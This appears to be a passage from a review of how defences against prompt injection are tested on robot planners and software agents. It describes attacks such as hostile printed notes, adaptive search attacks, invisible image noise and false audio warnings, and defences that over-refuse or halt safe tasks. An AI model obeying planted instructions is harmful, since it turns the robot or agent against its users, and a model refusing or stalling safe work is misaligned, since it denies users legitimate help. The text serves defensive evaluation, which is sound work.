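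Harmless tasks should include some that resemble attacks. If they are all easy, the test can miss false stops, just as it can miss failures when the attacks are weak. Masking has no effect on a task when the robot doesn't need to read any labels, but it could disable a robot that sorts medicine by the name on the box. A GPT-4 filter that Yin and colleagues placed between the planner and the robot's controls stopped some hazardous actions, but it also rejected a substantial number of the safe tasks.

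Safe tasks are useful for another reason, which is that incompetence can look like caution. One planner in SafeAgentBench, CoELA, achieved the hazardous goal in only 16% of the detailed tasks without refusing any of them. To estimate how much of a low rate is deliberate, Yin and colleagues compare each hazardous task with a safe one of similar length. Let θ be the planner's success rate on safe tasks that it doesn't refuse, and α the chance that it notices the danger in a hazardous task that it doesn't refuse. Then

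P(success on an unrefused hazardous task) = θ(1 − α)

If a planner's success rate is low on hazardous tasks and just as low on safe ones, α is near zero and the planner is bad at planning. In tests of nine planners, poor planning explained more of the failures than deliberate avoidance did for every planner. A defence can likewise lower ASR by making the planner worse at planning.

A defence's checks can also cause delays, which are sometimes dangerous. If the robot waits for each check, every task takes longer. If it keeps moving, an arm travelling at half a metre per second covers a metre during a two-second check. Liu and colleagues suggest running quick geometric checks at every step and slower checks by a large model less often. The engineers should measure the delay on the robot's own computer, including the slowest cases, because a check can arrive too late even when the average delay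 is short. Attacks can also slow a robot without making it fail its task. In VLA-Risk, OpenVLA took about 21 more steps on average to finish the tasks it still completed despite misleading text.

Finally, the engineers should measure recovery, meaning whether the robot finishes its proper task after the defence steps in. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a detector for adversarial patches and tests it in simulation on OpenVLA and π0, both from 2024. In one set of 100 episodes, a patch reduced task success to 0%, and intervening after detection raised it to 64%. On longer tasks, the same attack reduced success to 7%, and the defence raised it to 42%. An alarm that only halted the arm would have blocked the attacker's goal just as well but completed none of these tasks. However, the paper describes the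 episodes as using attacks that the detector had caught, so the figures may leave out those it missed.

### How many trials are enough

When a test records no successful attacks, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

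p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

Samarakoon and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 5,400 trials of text masking, which gives an upper bound of about 0.06% on the attack success rate. But the trials were ten repeats of 540 distinct cases, built from 60 photographs of only 20 notes, so they were far from independent and the bound depends heavily on what counts as one trial.

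| What counts as one trial | n | 95% upper bound on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Each call to a model | 5,400 | 0.06% |
| Each combination of photograph, command and model | 540 | 0.6% |
| Each photograph | 60 | 4.9% |
| Each attack text | 20 | 14% |

The top row is reasonable if the question is whether the same photographs would produce the same answers tomorrow. If the concern is a note that the team didn't write, the sample is the 20 texts and the bound is near 14%.

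Even that bound may be too favourable to the defence, because the five notes that merely labelled a place never worked on an undefended model and so could not reveal a weakness in the masking. That leaves at most 15 informative texts and a bound of about 18%. All these figures also assume that future notes resemble the tested ones. An adaptive attacker looks for a note that works where those failed, and repeating fixed attacks any number of times cannot bound how often such an attacker would succeed.

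The same arithmetic applies to false stops. If a defence causes no false stops on 20 harmless commands, the upper bound on its false-stop rate is again near 14%, which would allow up to 28 false stops a day for a robot that receives 200 commands daily. Supporting a claim of less than 5% takes 59 different commands without a false stop, and a claim of less than 1% takes 299, which can't be reached by repeating the same 20 commands fifteen times.

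Published margins of error often don't account for these problems. RoboJailBench reports some results as 0% with a standard error of zero, because the usual formula gives zero whenever every trial has the same outcome. With 100 images, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3%. The margins on RoboJailBench's security rates match the formula for independent trials only if each image is counted four times, once for each attack, which treats 100 scenes as 400 separate trials. In VLA-Risk, the six attack rates for driving, from 22.2% to 66.7%, are all multiples of one ninth, so they may rest on as few as nine cases, even though the driving part of the benchmark has 1,800 episodes.

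### When the checker shares the planner's weaknesses

Many gates use a second language model to judge the planner's output. A tester might give this checker a set of faulty plans and find that it catches 90% of them. GPT-4o followed printed notes in 27% of trials, so it is tempting to multiply 27% by the 10% that the checker misses and expect an ASR of 2.7%. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(checker fails, given that the planner has failed)

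The 10% came from ordinary faulty plans, not from plans produced by a hostile note. If a note that deceives the planner always deceives the checker too, the second factor is 1 and the attack success rate stays at 27%.

In the verification defence that Samarakoon and colleagues tested, the checker was the same model as the planner, called again in a new conversation. It received the original command, the proposed plan and the same photograph as the planner, with the note still in it. Gong and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a "circular dependency", because one jailbreak or prompt injection may defeat both the robot's model and its guard.

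A checker bought from another company may still be fooled by the same attack as the planner. One of the twenty notes, which claimed an operator's authority, succeeded in 80% of trials on average across three models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A checker without a language model, such as a gate based on formal logic, isn't independent either if it relies on the same forged scene description as the planner.

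Gong and colleagues recommend "asymmetric monitoring", which means choosing a checker that fails in different ways from the model it monitors. For example, a written note can't mislead a distance sensor that stops the arm near a person. To test whether the checker and planner fail independently, engineers should count the checker's misses in the trials where the planner failed, and the adaptive attack should target both together. Liu and colleagues also want benchmarks to record the size of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

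The model that scores the results can have the same problem. In SafeAgentBench, GPT-4 wrote plans, judged whether they would succeed and, in the filter test, checked them for danger. GPT-4 could miss the same hazard in all three roles, which is a good reason to have people or the simulator check a sample of the scores.

### What the available benchmarks cover

In their June 2026 survey, Gong and colleagues make four complaints about how researchers test attacks and defences on robots. There is no shared benchmark, so a result depends heavily on the test the researchers built. There are no standard metrics, so the survey had to compare studies using labels such as "high" and "medium". Many papers claim that a defence preserves performance, but few report any loss in numbers, even though a robot that sees or plans less well may itself be dangerous. Most testing takes place in simulation, on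 stored data or on a few types of robot.

Four benchmarks go some way towards answering these complaints.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Attacks | Setting | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJailBench | 590 images, each with a harmful and a harmless command | Four, all through the command | Model output only | Two |
| VLA-Risk | 296 scenarios, 3,784 episodes | Misleading text in images, impossible commands | Simulation and recorded driving scenes | None |
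| AttackVLA | Four sets of simulated tasks, three tasks on a real arm | Nine, including patches and backdoors | Simulation, with three attacks on the real arm | Four and some combinations, against one backdoor in simulation |
| SafeAgentBench | 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks | None, only plain hazardous requests | Simulation | Two |

Some studies are beginning to use the same tasks and test data. VLA-Risk and AttackVLA both draw on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and the patch detector's designers used it too. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* takes its unsafe instructions from SafeAgentBench and uses them to test two guardrails, RoboGuard and MADRA. It reports a bypass rate and a hazard success rate for each attack, so readers can see how many attacks got past a guardrail but did not cause a hazard.

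A poor score on a shared test may reflect the inputs a defence was given as much as the defence itself. RoboGuard needs a map of the scene and a set of rules, which the testers had to supply for RoboJailBench's images. Yeke and colleagues also found that words such as "boiling" or "violently" could disappear when the system translated a command into function calls, leaving RoboGuard with a harmless-looking plan to check.

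Benchmarks still measure attack success inconsistently. RoboJailBench counts a jailbreak as successful when the model answers "okay" instead of "deny", AttackVLA uses three kinds of attack success rate, and VLA-Risk uses two, with opposite meanings for images and commands. Reporting of defences' side effects has improved more, since the three benchmarks that include defences also measure performance on harmless tasks.

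Physical testing remains the largest gap. AttackVLA is the only one of the four with a real robot, and it used the arm to test attacks but not defences. None of the four reports a new search for attacks with each defence in place. The highest grade any of them currently provides for a defence is therefore (fixed attacks, simulation), and the company with the fruit-sorting robot would itself have to run the adaptive search and the tests on a moving arm.

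## What tests on language-model agents have shown

Adaptive attacks are more common in research on software agents, language models that read email, browse the web and operate other programs for a user. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared file or a calendar entry. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through its tools rather than from the user.

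Many of these studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. An agent works through office tasks, such as managing Slack channels or planning travel, and one of its tools returns text the attacker wrote. The benchmark then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as deleting a file. AgentDojo supplies only fixed attacks, and developers soon built defences that stopped nearly all of them.

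### How the defences work

The simplest defences change only the prompt, so developers can use them even with a model they rent from another company. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model which part to attend to. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it.

Detectors are separate programs that read an agent's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks like an attack. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. Data Sentinel and MELON are more elaborate, and depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model the incoming text with instructions to ignore it and repeat a secret key, and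 flags the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs lead to the same action, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the tools' output and not from the user.

Other developers train the model itself to distinguish instructions from data. StruQ puts the two in separate fields of the prompt and fine-tunes the model on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign is a model made by applying this training to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024.

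### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), which reports their attacks on twelve defences. Ten were the defences against prompt injection described above, and the other two were meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

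The researchers tested twelve defences with four kinds of attacker. A gradient method uses the model's internal values to work out which changes to a text would help the attack. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model tries texts on the defended system and learns from the scores they receive. In the search method, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the better ones are used in the next round, for up to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online contest to defeat the defences. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods that seemed most likely to work and used the test from the defence's original paper, so the results cannot be used to rank the defences.

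Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but reinforcement learning got past it in every case. StruQ also failed in every case. The other two defences were designed to stop jailbreaks. RPO, which adds a computed protective prompt, let through 98% of attacks, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, let through all of them. The team checked the successful attacks by hand because automated scoring was easy to fool. In one early run against StruQ, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it.

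The search covered seven of the defences on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, which allows a closer comparison.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
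| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard, but against the search-based attack, MELON lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points and PIGuard by 29. PIGuard's was the only large reduction in the table, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

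Testing a defence against only a fixed attack can exaggerate its benefit. A fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time on the ordinary Llama 3.3 and 5% on Meta SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. A search for a working attack succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 3.3 and 96% on Meta SecAlign, so the training lowered the success rate by 4 points instead of 30. The training did make attacks slower to find, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

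The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, another 2025 model, even with no defence, so only the search can show whether defences help. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences protect the model no better than having no defence, but the 28-point drop with Spotlighting, over 80 scenarios, is too large to dismiss as chance. They expect that the difference would disappear with a bigger search, which is plausible but untested.

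The successful attack texts help explain why the defences failed. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request to the model, so attackers presented their own task as a step the request required. Detectors look for wording that resembles known attacks, so attackers wrote text that read like routine office procedure. A detector strict enough to catch such text would also block a lot of genuine office correspondence. Models trained to separate instructions from data often followed the attacker's instructions when the text imitated a message from the system. The attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

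### The human testers

Contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes each wrote a text for the agent to come across in its data, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which systems had a defence. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it pools the efforts of up to several hundred of them but counts only one run of the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A developer who can use only one method would therefore do reasonably well with the search, but its failure to find an attack is weaker evidence of security than the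 same result from a contest.

Most individual submissions failed. On GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded in any challenge. There were five defences, each tested on six models, and contestants attacked each scenario with and without the defence. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, the success rate was higher with the defence on. This is probably not because the defences helped the attackers. Different people put different amounts of effort into each version, and some may have reused a text that had worked on the other one, so the rates per submission are too noisy to rank most of the defences. The pattern is clearer for MELON, which lowered the success rate on five of the six models.

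### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

All twelve defences depend on a model recognising or resisting hostile text. CaMeL, a design from 2025, instead limits what any text can cause the agent to do. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this as applying classical software security principles.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's address in an email and send her a report. The first model sees only this request, which is trusted, and writes the whole plan: open the email, extract the address, send the report. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but it can't use any tools. As the program carries out the plan, it records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each action. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files,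 the program doesn't delete them, because the first model finished the plan before the email was opened and the plan includes no deletion.

The attacker can still try to change a value within the plan, for example by getting the second model to return the wrong address. To prevent this, the rules can forbid sending a private report to an address that came from an untrusted source. But the user in this example asked for an address from an email, so a strict rule would also block the legitimate request or interrupt the user for approval. CaMeL also can't correct false data, so if an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, an agent that summarises the email will repeat the error.

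CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but reports differ on how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports much better security than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the agent's choice of tools, with a "comparatively modest" reduction in usefulness. Nasr and colleagues, however, write that designs of this type suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. CaMeL is designed to prevent a file's contents from determining an agent's actions, so it is poorly suited to tasks that require this, such as working through a to-do list stored in a file.

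Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL, explaining that in most of their scenarios the attack was bound to fail because the agent makes its plan without seeing the attacker's text. Their reasoning is sound, but five of CaMeL's ten designers were on the team, so an attempt by outside researchers would be useful. The team recommends testing such designs on tasks where the next step depends partly on the data. CaMeL has so far done well against fixed attacks. Its structure is also a strong argument for its security, though that argument covers actions outside the plan better than false values within it.

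### Injection rates for recent models

Developers of the largest models now use adaptive attacks during development. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) describes a set of such attacks that the company runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini. In one type, a language model suggests new attacks based on the results of earlier ones. Six of the paper's twelve authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. Five months later, the search in that study still succeeded in every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences, with a median of 13 queries. These results are for a 2025 model and can't replace a test of Gemini 4.

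Developers can also use adaptive attacks in training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training a model on a fixed collection of attacks repeatedly failed. Computing new attacks against the model throughout its training worked, but only protected against the types of attack used. OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained GPT-Red by self-play and then trained its main models to resist it.

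The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. However, the test used the same type of attacker as the model's training, so 0.21% probably understates the risk from an attacker with different methods.

An outside benchmark gives higher figures. Gray Swan, a security company, collected 1,810 injection attacks from contests it held up to April 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Astra came out months later, so for this model they are fixed attacks. Within 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded 8.5% of the time on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If repeated attempts at a scenario are independent, the average rate p for a single attempt satisfies

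1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ ≥ 0.085

which makes p at least 0.6% for Astra. The same calculation gives at least 2.1% for Sol. The true averages are higher if a few weak scenarios account for most of the successes.

In Anthropic's tests, the attack success rate depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reported the figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%.

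Testers cannot reliably calculate the risk from repeated attempts using the success rate for one. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was lower than the 86% predicted for ten, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Testers therefore need to run the repeated attempts and report the success rate after several different numbers of attempts.

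Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, reports that by June adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for one attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the rate after all 200, attacks almost never succeeded in that setting. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the best result that Anthropic had seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

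None of these rates should be carried over to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November 2026. A newer version isn't always more resistant. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 showed that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and that OpenAI only partly corrected the problem. Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, but developers use similar training against both, so resistance to injection needs to be tested again too.

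### Whether real attackers have the same advantages

Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A developer could fairly object that real attackers have less time, don't know which defence they face and see less of the system. The study's data can be used to partly check this objection.

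Time mattered little in these tests. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which anyone with an account on a commercial service could send. The medians exclude scenarios that the search never broke, so the hardest cases would take longer.

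Knowing the defence helps attackers, but they can often succeed without that knowledge. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with MELON's paper and code. The contestants didn't know whether there was a defence, and they beat every challenge.

The strongest objection to these results is that the tests gave attackers more access than a real attacker may have. The automated search received the agent's responses and, for detectors, the confidence score behind each decision. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what a stranger's agent did with them. They can practise on a copy of a commercial product, but not on a company's private system with its own prompts and filters.

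Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra is closer to this situation because the attackers had no feedback from Astra. Their success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 90% or more in the 2025 experiments. The lack of feedback and Astra's better training probably both contributed to the difference, but the published results don't separate their effects.

The risk also depends on how many agents an attacker can target. In the contest, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON and extended reasoning. At that rate, an attacker with only one try at a particular person's agent would usually fail, but one who sent such texts to 1,000 agents could expect about four successes.

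Real attacks will therefore often have lower success rates than the adaptive attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers. But this doesn't justify the near-zero success rates reported in the original papers. Even AgentDojo's ready-made attack, which requires no skill, feedback or knowledge of the defence, succeeded 28% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting.

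## Testing defences that filter, mask or separate untrusted instructions

Robot researchers have tried many of the defences that failed against adaptive attacks on software agents, including warnings in the prompt and filters for hostile text. With robots, a defence that ignores all words picked up by the camera or microphone can cause an accident, because the words may come from a road sign or someone shouting that a child is in the way, rather than from an attacker.

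### Warnings, second checks and masking against printed notes

The printed-note study by Samarakoon and colleagues allows the simplest comparison because it tested three defences in the same trials. The team ran 5,670 trials on undefended planners (5,400 with hostile notes and 270 with a harmless greeting), then repeated the 5,400 hostile-note trials with each defence. The defences were the warning to ignore text in the scene, masking text in the image, and the second call to the same model, which could also correct the plan.

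| Defence | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All three defences have the grade (fixed attacks, model output only).

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of notes a model mentions multiplied by the share of those it then obeys. For the undefended models, this gives 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27 for GPT-4o. Masking removes the note from the image, so the first factor falls to zero, and the ASR with it. A warning leaves the note in view, so it has to reduce the second factor. If GPT-4o still mentioned 35.1% of the notes after the warning, an ASR of 6.7% would mean that it obeyed about 19% of them, close to the rate for Qwen3-VL-32B with no warning.

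With the warning in place, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 6.7% of 1,800 trials, or about 120, and two notes accounted for half of these successes. One claimed that a calibration change had disabled the blue basket, and the other forbade its use. When the command spelled out the sorting rule, both notes succeeded in every trial, so the warning would not have stopped an attacker who knew to use them.

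Undefended ASR rose from 19.2% to 31.8% on GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the command spelled out the rule instead of naming only the destination. The added detail had seemed likely to help the planner. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the command had stated a rule to replace. The choice of model mattered just as much. A note telling the robot to move a carrot instead always succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash under two of the three commands and never on the other two models. A test with one command and one model could easily miss a combination in which the attack succeeds.

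Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that warnings work best on models that already explicitly reject notes. When attacks failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash had explicitly rejected the note in 29.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 11.2%. GPT-4o mostly didn't mention the note. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

The effect of warnings still varies between newer models. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested hostile text in images, outside robotics. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest filter used a second model to copy out the text, omit anything that looked like an injection, and pass the rest to the main model with a warning. This cut the rates to 32%, 3% and 16%, respectively. The main model still received the original image, which probably explains why the filter reduced attack success less than masking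 did. The study developed its attacks against undefended models and did not adapt them to the filter, so these rates do not show how well the filter would resist adaptive attacks.

Masking has also done well elsewhere. *Dyslexify* (2025) presents a method for making CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, less sensitive to misleading words in a picture. On one standard test, detecting the text and blurring it gave better protection than the paper's own method at every model size. However, blurring has to run on every image, and it removes information that the model may need.

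The printed-note results do not show that last drawback. When the note was only a greeting, the planners did as well under all three defences as without them, but their task was sorting plastic fruit into colour-coded baskets, which requires no reading. The zeros for masking also come from still photographs and fixed notes, so they do not cover lettering chosen to escape the text detector.

A more selective mask might keep useful signs readable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, propose one for smart glasses, whose wearers may rely on them to find an exit or avoid stairs. The mask scores each piece of text for suspicious content and covers only the high-risk parts. They report that, on photographs from more than 200 real places, it lowers attack success while largely preserving the original tasks. This result also has the grade (fixed attacks, model output only). The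 mask still depends on hostile text looking hostile, and the detectors for software agents failed because they relied on the same assumption.

### Signs that a robot should obey

A sign telling a car to turn right could steer it around a roadblock or off a cliff. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, therefore measured both how often models followed misleading text and how often they followed helpful text. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in two roles. As photo editors, the models faced 250 cases, with text such as a copyright warning or an order to make an obscene edit. As planners for a household robot, they faced 100 cases, with text such as a notice that the microwave was out of use or an order to drop what the robot was holding. The score recorded whether the model's plan was closer to the user's request or to the text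 in the picture.

Most undefended models ignored the text, even though they could read it. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A test that ran only attacks would have made it look perfectly secure.

Chang and colleagues propose a defence that separates perception from decision and uses three model calls. The first call lists every piece of text or symbol in the image without acting on it. The second compares this list with the user's command and with rules about which kinds of sign to obey, then labels the text helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan. If the label is "helpful", the planner follows the sign instead of the user's command. If it is "misleading", the planner is instructed to ignore the sign and do what the user asked.

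The team also tested the reading and judging calls separately. Each cell below gives the percentages of misleading and helpful text followed, in that order.

| Model | No defence | Reading only | Judging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 / 65.0 | 2.4 / 70.7 | 1.8 / 97.0 | 0.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 21.3 | 2.9 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 / 45.3 | 36.0 / 52.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 100.0 |
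| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 / 9.3 | 29.1 / 28.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 1.7 | 3.1 / 70.7 | 0.7 / 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 0.1 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 38.0 |

Reading the signs without judging them made six of the seven models more likely to follow misleading text. The paper's summary describes this step as moderately suppressing misleading behaviour, which is true only of GPT-4o. Judging the signs without a separate reading step made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignore all the signs, including the helpful ones. Combining the two steps worked much better than using either alone. The headline figure of over 95% of helpful cues kept holds for four of the seven models. Across both roles, the models followed misleading text in 2.46% of cases on average.

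In the comparison with six existing defences, a filter that removed every instruction embedded as written text stopped all the misleading ones on GPT-4o, but also all the helpful ones. Using text-recognition software to point out the writing cut the success of the strongest misleading text from 28.7% to 2.0%, but it also cut the use of helpful text from 53.3% to 29.0%. With the three-call defence, the misleading text succeeded 0.7% of the time and the helpful text was used 86.0% of the time. However, these comparisons come from the photo-editing role, and the table above probably does too, because its GPT-4o results largely match them. There is therefore less evidence about robots than the number of results suggests.

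Chang and colleagues also tested images carrying invisible noise, computed with full access to Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make it adopt a chosen plan. The noise succeeded in 85% to 94% of misleading cases without a defence, and in 34% to 56% with the three-call defence. JPEG compression lowered the success rate to between 3% and 8%. Compression also stopped "helpful" noise from working, which the researchers count as a drawback, but real safety warnings don't come as invisible noise. The relevant drawback would be any loss in the model's ability to read ordinary signs, which the noise test doesn't measure.

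For the physical test, the team mounted a camera on a small JetCobot arm run by GPT-4o. In the first case, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note beside the rabbit said its paint was wet. The undefended planner went ahead, while the defended one raised an alert. In the second, a picture containing the words "stop look around" made the undefended planner refuse a legitimate request, which the defended one completed. Both cases are illustrations, with no success rates. The defence's measured results are graded (fixed attacks, model output only), and its grade of (fixed attacks, moving robot) is based on a single misleading picture.

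An adaptive attacker would probably try to get its text labelled "helpful". It would only have to deceive the judging call, because the reading call is supposed to copy out everything, although Chang and colleagues argue that it would have to deceive both. A fake notice that the microwave is broken has the same wording as a real one, and the judge has no record of who put it up, so it cannot tell the two apart by reasoning about the words. Once the judge accepts the fake, the planner drops the user's command altogether. There is some sign of this problem in the study's own results, where text falsely announcing that the task was complete still caused trouble after the reading call had transcribed it, because it then acted as a second injection in the judge's prompt. Three calls in sequence also take longer than one, which matters in a moving car.

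### False warnings that halt a robot

Some attackers may only want to make a robot stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short false warnings, such as that a motor was overheating, into the transcript of what a household robot had heard. The attack needs no jailbreak because developers intend the model to halt when it receives such a warning. For each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, the transcript and its current task, and chose one of 25 actions.

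Steinberg and Gal tested seven versions of the robot's instructions on four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. One version trusted the audio and was the baseline, and the other six were defences. They counted hard stops and also measured a wider "disruption success rate", which includes needless alerts to a person and replies that acknowledge the warning without proceeding with the task. The results below are averaged over the four models for the five most effective warnings.

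| Instruction to the model | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (baseline) | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Look for visual confirmation | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through a four-step check | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| Require three warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

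The last two prompts look like strong defences only if hard stops are the sole measure. The wider measure includes other forms of disruption, which were common. When told to distrust audio, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped in only 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept announcing that it would ignore the warning. Some of this disruption was the model's ordinary behaviour. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 points of the 98% to the attack, which implies that the model stalled in 66.5% of trials without one. Elsewhere, they put its highest rate without an attack at 59.8%, so the attack did increase disruption, but by an uncertain amount.

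The prompt that told models to distrust audio had a more serious drawback. With it, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. They may have rarely responded even without it, since across all prompts combined, a report of a small child approaching stopped the robot in just 2% of trials. Direct orders to stop worked far better than descriptions of a danger.

The registered-voice rule failed because the model received only a written transcript and had no voice to recognise. Speaker recognition would have to run before transcription and pass its result to the model. The rule requiring three warnings has a similar problem, because one loudspeaker can play all three. In tests of repeated attacks, two different warnings stopped each model more often than the same warning played twice, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency.

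The attack was more effective in longer conversations. Over four turns, the trusting version of Qwen3-VL-32B stopped in 87% of attacked turns, compared with 28% of isolated decisions. With an instruction to distrust audio, hard stops fell to 1%, but the attack still disrupted 71% of turns.

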